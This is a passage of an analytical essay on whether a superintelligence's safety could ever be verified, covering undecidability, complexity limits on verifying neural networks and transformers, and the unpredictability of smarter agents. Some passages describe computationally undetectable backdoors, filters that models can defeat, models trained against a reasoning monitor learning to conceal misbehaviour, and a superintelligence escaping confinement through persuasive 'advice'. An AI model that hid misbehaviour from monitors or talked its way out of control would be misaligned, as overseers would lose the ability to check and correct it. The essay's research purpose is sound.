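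Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of the reply. They argue that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, works only for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think a superintelligence would need a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and would take the whole state of the world as its input. The point about languages is weak, because people can write program A in a Turing-complete language too. CSER also mentions work that guarantees the correct implementation of an operating system. This example is stronger than CSER makes it, because an operating system runs whatever programs its users install, so engineers can evidently prove useful things about a program that runs arbitrary programs. The point about input is more serious, but it suggests that verification would be very hard rather than undecidable.

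### Programs that nobody designed to be provable

CSER's reply works best for software that people write line by line, because an engineer usually has a reason for each line and a proof of correctness can follow those reasons. A neural network gets its numbers, often billions of them, from training, which adjusts them until the network's outputs score well. Nobody chooses any particular number for a reason that a proof could use. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about a trained network, because the network is still one particular program. But engineers' success at proving things about software they designed to be verified gives us little reason to expect one.

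Work on the busy beaver problem casts doubt on CSER's further claim that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". The problem is to find which Turing machine with a given number of internal states runs longest on a blank tape before halting. A general method for solving it would also solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues used it to illustrate how hard containment would be, at a time when about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved.

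*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that an online collaboration has since settled whether each five-state machine halts. There are more than 16 trillion of these machines, but after removing redundant ones the collaborators had to analyse only 181,385,789. They did this without a universal method. They wrote programs that each settled a large family of machines, and the last 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of these 13 runs for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it falls into a repeating loop. Software for checking proofs confirmed the whole argument. The longest-running machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this result.

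The six-state machines are less encouraging, because for some of them the halting problem is open and, the collaborators believe, mathematically hard. Nobody designed these machines to be hard; people found them by examining small machines one after another. Trained AI systems also come from a search, though one that selects for good performance, and they are enormously larger. This suggests that a program can be very hard to analyse without anyone intending it, though it doesn't show that trained systems can't be proved safe. A network of fixed size that processes each input in a fixed number of steps always halts, and the obstacle to verifying it is the amount of computation a proof would take.

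### What Gödel's theorem adds

Strictly speaking, whether one particular program is safe can't be undecidable. If one algorithm always prints "safe" and another always prints "unsafe", one of them gives the right answer about that program, even if we don't know which. Undecidability applies only to infinite collections of questions. For a single program, what matters is whether anyone can prove the answer, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what can be proved.

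*Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* explains how incompleteness follows from Turing's result. Suppose a formal system proved only true statements and could prove, for every program, either that it halts or that it doesn't. Then we could find out whether any program halts by going through all possible proofs in order until we reached one that settled it. This would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists. For any sound formal system, some program never halts, but the system cannot prove that it never halts. If we put that program into HaltHarm as T, we get a program that is safe but that the system cannot prove safe.

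We can even write down such a program. Most of mathematics can be built on a short list of axioms called ZF, and Blanchard and colleagues describe a Turing machine with 748 states that halts only if it finds a contradiction in them. If ZF is consistent, HaltHarm with this machine inside never harms anyone, but ZF can't prove that. But anyone who trusts ZF already believes the program is safe, and a stronger system, which adds the axiom that ZF is consistent, can easily prove it. The stronger system has its own unprovable programs, and so on. Gödel's theorem therefore shows that each of these systems fails to prove some safe programs safe, but it doesn't give us a single program that every system fails to prove safe.

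Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, build a similar program to defeat an AI verifier. The verifier, A, can label a program harmless or harmful, or abstain, and it is accurate if it never makes a false claim. In simplified form, their program runs A on the program's own code, does harm if A labels it harmless, and otherwise stops. An accurate A cannot label this program harmless, because the program would then do harm. So as long as A always finishes and does no harm itself, the program stops and is harmless. People who trust A to be accurate can therefore prove the safety of a program that A can never label harmless.

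Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no AI system can be accurate, be trusted to be accurate, and also solve every problem that people can solve. They prove a comparable result about halting for verifiers that give probabilities, even if these may be off by as much as 25 percentage points. They acknowledge that these results concern the worst case and that a verifier could still handle a vast number of other programs. They also suggest, more speculatively, that very capable AI systems might come to refer to their own verifier, as the program in their proof does. That seems possible if a superintelligence can predict what its verifier will approve. But a developer who runs only approved programs would never run the program in the proof, so the developer would lose a harmless program and nobody would be in danger.

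The same is true of the incompleteness of formal systems. According to Gumbau Mezquita, any framework rich enough to reason about a general AI must either miss some genuine guarantees of safety or issue false certificates. Missing some guarantees is clearly better, because a sound verifier that does so only fails to approve some safe systems. Incompleteness would make superintelligence unverifiable only if the verifier could not approve any safe superintelligence.

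### Is complex behaviour beyond proof?

A superintelligence's safety might be unverifiable because its behaviour is too complex for any fixed verifier. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims to prove a result of this kind. Hasan encodes one interaction with an AI as a string of bits, x, containing the input, the output and a policy, such as a minimum stopping distance for a car. P(x) is the statement that the output complies with the policy on that input. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x. It is small for a million zeros and almost certainly large for a million coin flips. Hasan concludes that every sound formal verifier has a complexity threshold above which it fails to certify some compliant instances.

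The theorem behind this conclusion adapts one that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974. Suppose a verifier could prove that some string has a complexity of more than a million bits. We could write a short program that searches the verifier's proofs until it finds such a proof and then prints the string. If our program is 10,000 bits long, the string's complexity is at most 10,000 bits, so the verifier has proved something false. A sound verifier can therefore never prove a statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is large enough.

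However, a safety verifier only has to prove P(x), not that statement, and nothing in the theorem prevents this. Suppose the policy is that a car's commanded speed must not exceed 50 km/h, and the input x contains a million bits of random noise from a camera. The complexity of x is then enormous. The verifier can still certify every compliant x by reading the commanded speed and comparing it with 50, even though it can never prove how complex x is. With a suitable encoding, the example also meets Hasan's one assumption about policies, which is that compliant strings make up at least some fixed fraction of all strings of certain lengths.

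Hasan's conclusion therefore fails for any policy that a computer can check from the input and output. It holds for some other policies, such as a requirement that a program in the output never do harm however long it runs. But in those cases it follows from Turing's theorem, not from complexity.

Chaitin once suggested, mistakenly, that a set of axioms cannot prove a theorem that contains more information than the axioms do. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (Salehi, 2023) reviews the attempts to rescue this idea and gives a simple counterexample. Every formal system proves that a contradiction implies ψ, for any sentence ψ, including one far more complex than the axioms. Chaitin partly withdrew the idea in 1992. The threshold in his theorem is also a poor measure of what a verifier can do. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) showed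 that the threshold depends on how we number programs, and that for any formal system some numbering brings it down to zero.

Hasan recommends that an AI attach a proof of compliance to each of its outputs. This may well be a good idea, but it is hard to reconcile with the claimed result. A program that checks such proofs is a fixed verifier, so if Hasan's conclusion were right, some compliant outputs would have no proof that the program could accept.

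### Would a superintelligence have to be unprovable?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that generality makes a system unverifiable. He says a truly general AI must be able to express any computation, so Rice's and Gödel's theorems apply to it. In his view, limiting the AI to finite hardware doesn't avoid the problem. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. It follows that no algorithm can certify safety properties across all possible finite hardware configurations.

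A developer needs a guarantee for the hardware in the data centre, not for every configuration that could exist. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search could in principle decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, and that even a general AI could be verified "for one fixed structure at one instant". His remaining objection, like part of Yampolskiy's argument, applies only to designs that let a system rewrite itself.

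Suppose that, for some specification, a computer can check whether any given output is acceptable, giving no output is always acceptable, and the AI affects the world only through its outputs. Now add a filter to any superintelligent program R that releases an output only if it passes the check. We can prove, without understanding R, that the filtered program meets the specification. If R already met the specification, the filter never blocks anything, and the filtered program gives exactly the same outputs as R. Therefore, if any superintelligence could meet such a specification, there could also be one that provably meets it.

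Most of the harms people fear don't meet these conditions. No existing program can read a plan or a chemical formula and tell whether using it would lead to a catastrophe. If the output is software, Rice's theorem implies that a filter that blocks all harmful software must also block some harmless software. A superintelligence might also affect the world through its hardware or the people who run it. These problems could make verification extremely difficult, but they come from the specification and the model of the world, and undecidability doesn't show that they are insoluble.

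The theorems of Turing, Rice, and Alfonseca and colleagues show that no method works for every program. Gödel's theorem goes a little further, because for each formal system it identifies a safe program that the system cannot certify. Another system can certify that program, so it doesn't follow that any single program defeats every method. A permanent ban would need the much stronger claim that no method works for any superintelligent program that people could build. To prove that, someone would have to show that superintelligence requires a feature that rules out proof, and the ability to run arbitrary computations is not such a feature.

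## Do limits on computing time block verification?

Turing's theorem assumes a machine with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without new input, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. Given enough time, somebody could therefore find out, for any program on a real computer, whether it ever stops or ever produces an output on a list of forbidden ones.

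But there may never be enough time to check every possible prompt. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹, possible prompts of 100 tokens, which is only a paragraph. If every atom in the observable universe had been a computer checking a billion billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have checked fewer than one in 10³⁵⁰ of these prompts. Faster hardware barely helps, because a computer 50,000 times as fast could check prompts only one token longer in the same time.

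*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in the worst case, a sound verifier that sees only a model's inputs and outputs needs a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs, because the model could behave well on every prompt but one. A faster verifier has to use other information, such as how the model works inside.

### Hard problems and very hard ones

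Complexity theory studies how the time or memory that a problem requires grows with the problem's size. It counts a method as fast if the time grows polynomially, which roughly means that doubling the size multiplies the time by no more than a fixed factor. Trying every combination of yes-or-no settings is not fast, because each extra setting doubles the time. Three labels matter for verification:

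- **NP-complete.** NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers somebody can check quickly with the help of a certificate. "Does this system ever give a harmful output?" is often such a problem, and the certificate is an input that produces the harm. The NP-complete problems are the hardest ones in NP, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of NP.
- **coNP-complete.** These are the same problems with "yes" and "no" swapped. "Is this system harmless on every input?" is often one of them. A single bad input refutes it, but if the answer is "yes", there may be no short proof.
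- **EXPSPACE-complete.** These are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

Nobody has found a fast (polynomial-time) method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is true, there is no fast method for coNP-complete problems either. For EXPSPACE-complete problems, mathematicians have proved that no fast method exists. Both the conjecture and the proof rule out only methods that are fast on every instance. A method could still be fast on most instances, or fast enough at the sizes people care about.

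### Hardness results for neural networks

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. These properties are linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, for example that one output is always the lowest when the first input is above 1,000.

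The difficulty arises because each ReLU unit switches between two behaviors, outputting its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a network with one input x and two units might output ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). If x is positive, this is x − 0, which equals x. If x is negative, it is 0 − (−x), which also equals x. Checking these two cases proves that the output equals the input for infinitely many values of x. With 300 units there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one.

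Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, prove a similar result for models that might leak a secret. It covers any model that runs in polynomial time, given a limit on prompt length and a fixed test for what counts as a leak. For models that always give the same output to the same prompt, deciding whether some prompt causes a leak is NP-complete, and certifying that no prompt does is coNP-complete. If NP ≠ coNP, a second widely believed conjecture, then any sound verifier that runs fast and works from short certificates must reject some models that never leak.

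Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, applies the same idea to policies, which are rules that assign an output to each input. The proof starts from a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and builds a policy that acts safely on exactly those settings that make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ settings, and checking that is a standard coNP-complete problem. (Yao assumes only that a system can produce any pattern of answers on m inputs, while the proof needs 2ᵐ of them. For neural networks this is easy to repair, since a small network can represent any short formula.)

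Yao also claims that the barrier applies to realistic safety standards, such as an error rate of one in a billion. The theorem doesn't support this, because it covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ. For m = 29 that bound is about 1.9 in a billion, so the theorem applies, but an ordinary computer could try all 537 million inputs. For m = 30 or more the bound is below one in a billion, so the theorem no longer applies. There is therefore no input size at which the theorem shows this standard to be infeasible to check. Someone who tested three billion random inputs without a failure could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below one in a billion, as long as the inputs in use came from the same distribution as the tests.

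The strongest of these results concerns transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers use attention, in which each position in the text collects information from other positions. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified kind in which each attention step selects a single position, whereas an ordinary transformer takes a weighted average over many. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input, of any length, is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same inputs. If "accepts" stands for "responds harmfully", a transformer that accepts nothing is safe, so the first problem amounts to checking safety.

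The proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues uses transformers that check enormous counters. For each n, they describe a transformer that grows only polynomially with n but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols. If that input triggered harm, the transformer would be unsafe by the definition but safe in practice, because nobody could ever write the input down. Real models have a maximum input length, and once the specification includes one, the problem drops to coNP, as in Feng and Stiller's setting. That is still hard in the worst case, but the EXPSPACE result has little bearing on the models people use. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode such counters and may be easier to verify.

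### Flaws that no examiner could find in time

A problem can be NP-complete and still be easy in nearly every case that comes up in practice. Cryptography needs more than NP-completeness, because a code is useless if most messages are easy to decipher. It relies on problems for which people can produce hard instances whenever they want. Several results use such problems to hide flaws in AI systems.

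Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022, according to Feng and Stiller's summary, that a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can contain a computationally undetectable backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that somebody plants to trigger later, and it is computationally undetectable if no examiner with a realistic amount of computing time can tell the classifier from a clean one. The result assumes that certain cryptographic problems are hard. If they are, no efficient examiner can certify clean classifiers of this kind by inspection while rejecting those with a backdoor. The examiner might still learn something from another source, such as a trustworthy record of how the developer trained the classifier.

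*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that run outside a language model and block harmful prompts or outputs. Its main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no prompt filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The theorem assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals and that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are messages that somebody can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, a weaker cryptographic assumption is enough, and the result covers every polynomial-time filter.

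Ball and colleagues prove a limit on filtering a model's outputs. For any model, there are a second model with a similar running time and a standard of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem covers cases where it isn't, and they give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

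"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" concedes that the models in its proofs may be contrived, but replies that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, thieves took over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. That is a good reason not to rely on external filters alone, but it doesn't establish the paper's broader conclusion that nobody can separate an AI's intelligence from its judgment. The theorems show only that some models defeat external filters. They don't cover a verifier that can read the model's weights or that helps to decide how developers build the model.

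### Who chooses the hard case?

All these theorems are about the hardest systems in some class, so it matters how the system being verified was chosen. An adversary, such as a dishonest developer or a superintelligence allowed to design its successor, can deliberately pick a hard one, and the cryptographic results suggest that this wouldn't be difficult. But whoever proposes a system can be required to prove that it is safe. A sound verifier will reject a system that it can't analyse, so the adversary gains nothing unless somebody runs the system anyway.

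A designer who wants approval will instead pick a case that is easy to verify. If a huge network computes a car's speed y, for example, the designer can enforce a limit of 50 by adding a last step that outputs 50 − ReLU(50 − y). This output is never more than 50, whatever the rest of the network does.

Yao argues that the worst case matters more for advanced AI, because a capable system with bad goals would search for the situations in which its safeguards fail, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario". This is a strong argument against relying on average behaviour, and it undermines the test with three billion random inputs. It shows that a proof should cover all inputs, but it gives no reason to think that every capable system is hard to prove things about. The worst input for a given system is different from the system that is hardest for a given verifier to check.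 The speed limit above, for example, holds on every input, including any that an attacker chooses, and it is still trivial to prove.

Trained networks are the most important case and the least understood. Training doesn't normally optimise a network to be either easy or hard to verify. Katz and colleagues found that their method could ignore many of the units in trained networks, which reduced the search by a factor of ten or more. This is encouraging, but their networks were tiny by today's standards. If training rewards a model for passing inspection, it can also favour networks that are hard to verify, as an adversary would. Großmann cites experiments in which training models against a monitor that read their written reasoning encouraged them to conceal misbehaviour. Nobody knows whether large trained networks are typically close to the worst case.

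### What people have managed to verify

In the best-known success, Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They had developed their method for these networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units and, according to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022), about 13,000 parameters. Earlier tools could handle perhaps 20 units. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. The method avoids checking anything like 2³⁰⁰ cases because it considers both settings of a unit only when it has to.

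The problem was also unusually small and well defined. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) lists just five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and five possible outputs, such as a weak left turn. There were ten desired properties, and for some of them the method found a violation in the first region of inputs it examined. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that this approach works only for properties that can be expressed as linear combinations of variables. "Don't turn unnecessarily" can be expressed that way when the inputs are distances and angles, but nobody knows how to do the same for "don't help anyone start a pandemic".

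Tools for networks like these have improved a great deal since 2017, and their developers compare them in an annual competition. Bergsträßer and colleagues write that transformers are still "largely out of reach". Recent work tries to make the problem easier by restricting what has to be verified.

Feng and Stiller describe a restricted class of attention models that a verifier can certify in polynomial time. In these models, each position can first collect information only from a short window of nearby tokens, and then a single attention step combines the whole prompt. The permitted prompts must also follow a pattern that a finite automaton (a simple machine with a fixed number of states) can recognise. The method still has to list every possible content of a window, and with a vocabulary of 50,000, a window of three tokens has about 10¹⁴ possibilities. Certification becomes coNP-complete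 again if the model has two attention steps that range over the whole prompt, and large language models typically have dozens.

Another approach is to replace the transformer with something simpler. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) use C-RASP, a small programming language for the kind of computation that transformers can learn. A C-RASP program counts symbols and compares the counts. For example, a program with four rules can check whether the brackets in a text are balanced. Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into a language that engineers use for embedded control systems, then verify them with existing tools. Although verifying C-RASP programs is undecidable in general, learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds for each of their benchmarks. However, they learn the programs directly from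 examples, because nobody has a practical way to translate an ordinary trained transformer into C-RASP. A proof about the program therefore doesn't apply to a transformer that does the same task.

Agarwal and colleagues start from a single-layer transformer. They approximate it with a weighted automaton, a finite automaton whose transitions carry numbers, because computer scientists already know how to analyse these. The conversion needs the model's output for every pair of strings up to some cut-off length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a cut-off of two tokens, that makes about 6 × 10¹⁸ pairs. The automaton may be easy to check, but the work of building it grows exponentially with the cut-off length, and the automaton was supposed to avoid exponential growth.

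People can also restrict the inputs to a set small enough to test in full. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in language models and ran each model on every prompt in a set of 4,096. For that set, the result is as conclusive as a proof. In the 30 cases where a model leaked its secret, testing only 256 random prompts would have missed every leak about 41% of the time. However, in one of 48 cases the verdict changed when the prompts ran in batches instead of one at a time, so the guarantee holds only if people later run the model the same way it was tested.

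The networks in these examples are either tiny, or large but confined to a few thousand prompts, and nothing comparable exists for a general-purpose AI. If P ≠ NP, no future research will produce a verifier that is always right and fast on every network. As with undecidability, this permanent limit wouldn't rule out verifying a superintelligence. But the kinds of system that verifiers can handle today are far less capable than the models companies already sell. Nobody has shown that a system can keep a structure that is easy to check and still be superintelligent, so it is an open question whether a superintelligence built to be checked could be verified.

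## Can people foresee what a smarter agent will do?

One argument against verifying that a superintelligence is safe relies only on its being smarter than people, not on a theorem about programs or on the system's design. If people can't foresee what a smarter agent will do, they can't know in advance that it will do no harm.

The idea began as a problem with writing fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. In a passage that *Vingean uncertainty* quotes, he recalled that the editor John Campbell had rejected a similar attempt, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended the problem to history, writing that once technology produces greater than human intelligence, "our models must be discarded". He also made several forecasts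 about that era in the same essay, so he presumably thought people could foresee some things.

Yudkowsky (2007) separated two claims in Vinge's school of thought. The modest one is that smarter minds would make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The strong one is that the future would be "absolutely unpredictable", because anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would have to play at its level.

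### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the strong claim into a proof by contradiction, which he repeats in *On Controllability of AI*. By unpredictability he means that people cannot precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a system will take to reach its goals, even if they know the goals. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
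2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof works only if the supposition covers every decision. Somebody who foresaw 39 of an engine's 40 moves might get the last one wrong and lose the game. That person would not be as good as the engine, so there would be no contradiction. The proof therefore shows at most that everybody would get some decision wrong, not that they would be wrong about any particular decision, such as whether the system will stop when its operator presses a button.

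The second step assumes that the prediction arrives in time to be useful. A reader of *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, objected that people could work out Deep Blue's moves by hand on paper. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to follow one second of its search. The person could predict Deep Blue's moves in principle, but too slowly to play like it in a real game.

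The third step fails for people who have tools. Someone who ran a second copy of Deep Blue with the same position and settings could predict the original's next move. They could also play that move themselves and win many games without being a great chess player. Arbital allows for this by saying that people can't predict a superhuman program's moves "without machine aid". A copy is less useful for judging whether a superintelligence is safe, because running the copy means running the system whose safety is in doubt. The copy would also need the same inputs as the original, and most of those would come from the outside world.

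No unaided person could predict every decision of a superintelligence. This is a limit in principle, and it follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence. Yampolskiy grants that statistical predictions could still do better than random guessing, and that people can make AI safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design. But he concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That conclusion follows only if it is impossible to know that a system is safe without predicting each of its actions.

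### What a spectator knows about a chess engine

A spectator watching a strong chess engine play an amateur usually can't predict its next move, but can predict that the engine will win and knows that every move will be legal.

These two predictions are justified in different ways. An engine typically lists the legal moves in a position and then searches for the best one. To show that it always plays legally, a programmer has to check that the list contains only legal moves and that the engine only plays moves from the list. The programmer doesn't need to understand how the engine compares moves, so the proof would still hold if the engine got better at comparing them.

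Predicting an agent exactly means knowing which action it will take in every situation. Verifying that it is safe requires knowing only that its action in every situation will be one of the safe ones. The two tasks would be the same if each situation had a single safe action and people knew which one it was, but usually there are many. For example, chess has 20 legal opening moves, and knowing that an engine will choose one of them doesn't help anyone to play well. Yampolskiy's second step fails for properties such as safety, because a person who knows only that an agent's actions are safe cannot make the same decisions as the agent.

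We predict that the engine will win based on its goal and its strength. *Vingean uncertainty* uses its title to name this state of mind: as a program becomes more capable, we become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome. The entry illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. On every turn, a spectator estimates how likely Deep Blue would be to choose each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The spectator's prediction of the next move is therefore the same for both players. But a surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good one that the spectator missed, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

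Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an agent surprises people in proportion to its advantage in intelligence. RandomBlue is also a counterexample to this rule, because its moves are as hard to guess as Deep Blue's, yet the spectator can expect to beat it.

Confidence that an agent will achieve its goal is reassuring only if we know the goal. Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal. If a superintelligence had an unknown goal, we could be sure that it would succeed and still not know whether people would survive. Some forecasts that look impressive have the same weakness. In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere at a large fraction of the speed of light. This prediction could come true whether or not people survived.

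People may be unable to predict what an AI will bring about even if they know its goal. The notes for a talk called *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* summarise a dispute about this between Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Legg held that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve physically. Yudkowsky answered that he was trying to prove only its intentions. Both positions seem defensible, but proving that an AI has good intentions would not show that the world will end up in a safe state, because a well-meaning system can be wrong about what its actions will cause.

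### Processes with no shortcut

Some processes are unpredictable for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out how it will behave is to go through almost as many computational steps as the process itself takes. He illustrates this with cellular automata, rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule.

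Some of these rules have a shortcut. For two of his automata, Wolfram finds the colour of a cell after a million steps in only 20 steps of calculation, because 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits. Other rules appear to have no shortcut, though that is usually a conjecture. Wolfram notes that some formula for the result always exists, but it is a shortcut only if it is easy to evaluate.

Irreducibility is a problem even for a forecaster who knows everything about the starting state, whereas chaos is a problem because the forecaster lacks some of that information. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* shows that the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by 5¹², or about 244 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a bumper. Nobody can measure the ball's position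 more finely than the size of an atom, so nobody can predict its path beyond about twelve bounces. But we know the ball will stay inside the walls of the machine.

A short program shows how an irreducible process can also have a provable bound. The program controls a car's speed with an automaton that Wolfram calls rule 30. "a OR b" is 1 if at least one of a and b is 1, and "a XOR b" is 1 if exactly one is.

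```
Program C:
    row = a single 1 with endless 0s on both sides
    speed = 25
    repeat for ever:
        change every cell at once to:
            left neighbour XOR (cell OR right neighbour)
        if the middle cell is 1:
            speed = min(speed + 1, 50)
        otherwise:
            speed = max(speed - 1, 0)
        drive at speed
```

The first ten speeds are 26, 25, 26, 27, 28, 27, 26, 27, 28 and 27. The sequence of middle cells looks like a series of coin flips, and nobody knows a way to find the speed after a billion steps that is much quicker than working through them. But we can prove that the speed never leaves the range from 0 to 50. It starts at 25, and at every step the "min" and "max" keep it from going above 50 or below 0. A statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves is called an invariant. The proof would work for any rule, including one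 that nobody understood.

Irreducibility can still prevent a proof when safety depends on the details. If program C also did harm as soon as the middle cell was 1 a thousand times in a row, nobody would know how to prove it safe or unsafe, just as with program B and Goldbach's conjecture. Irreducibility therefore rules out some forecasts but not proofs of invariants, though a useful invariant may not exist.

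In *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, Wolfram says that people who write a system of constraints for AIs still won't know everything that will happen, because irreducibility always produces something unexpected. Program C is an example, since we can't work out its billionth speed from its speed limit. But verification requires only that nothing outside the specification happens. Wolfram strongly suspects that the behaviour of human brains is irreducible too, yet we trust pilots without being able to forecast their every movement.

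His other concern, according to The Decoder's *GenAI is just advanced automation not a panacea or an existential threat*, is that an AI under too much restriction will produce little that is new. This bears on the open question of whether a system that is easy to check could still be superintelligent. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, guessed that mathematical proofs about software would remain confined to "extremely-constrained applications".

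### Strategies that nobody thought to forbid

Vinge's worry is strongest when applied to writing the specification. Engineers can specify a speed limit because they already know that speed is dangerous. To write a specification for a superintelligence, people would have to anticipate the ways it could do harm, and it might find one they left out.

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. For a novice, a chess program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces. A superintelligence might be uncontainable in the wider world too.

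A smarter agent's actions are harder to foresee if it knows facts that its judges don't. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking somebody from the tenth century how people in the twentieth might cool a house. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room, but nobody in the tenth century would think of an air conditioner. Even an exact blueprint wouldn't show them why it works, because that requires knowing how pressure relates to temperature. Suppose a tenth-century ruler wanted to prevent anyone from cooling a hall, and banned ice, open shutters and diverted streams. An inspector could check the air conditioner's blueprint against the whole list and approve it.

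The ruler could do better by banning the result, so that nobody may make the hall colder than the courtyard. Such a specification doesn't need to list strategies, just as the proof about program C doesn't need to list the sequences that rule 30 might produce. But to apply the ban in advance, the inspector needs a model of the world that connects actions with results. A tenth-century model lacks the relevant gas law, so the inspector might validly deduce from it that the machine can't cool anything, even though it would cool the hall.

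A verifier's model has to include every kind of cause that the agent could use, but the verifier doesn't have to imagine every strategy. In Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe example, a program might use its transistors as a radio transmitter, escape onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. A proof that all the program's moves are legal would still be correct, because it covers only what happens on the board.

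People are probably the hardest part of the world to model. Vinge argued in 1993 that confining a superintelligence is impractical because it could offer "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. If it thought a million times as fast as its guards, it would have almost two years to plan for each minute of theirs. Nobody can prove that no advice would work without a theory of what people can be talked into, and there isn't one. Designers could reduce this difficulty by giving the system very few ways to communicate, but that would make the system less useful.

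### Is the limit permanent?

Whether a judge can recognise an air conditioner from its blueprint depends on what the judge knows. A modern engineer would recognise it, and a tenth-century inspector could too after learning some physics. The limit is therefore contingent for any particular strategy of this kind. It also depends on the domain. No opponent, however intelligent, can beat a person who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, as long as the game is confined to the board.

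In the real world, how well people can foresee what a smarter agent will do depends on how complete their knowledge is. Chemists understand ordinary chemical reactions well enough to be confident that no intelligence could use them to turn lead into gold. But people in the tenth century were wrong about what was possible, and *strong uncontainability* asks why we should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. This argument seems weaker for basic physics, which experimenters have tested very precisely, than for human psychology. A safety argument that relies on the conservation of energy therefore deserves more trust than one that relies on a guard who can't be persuaded.

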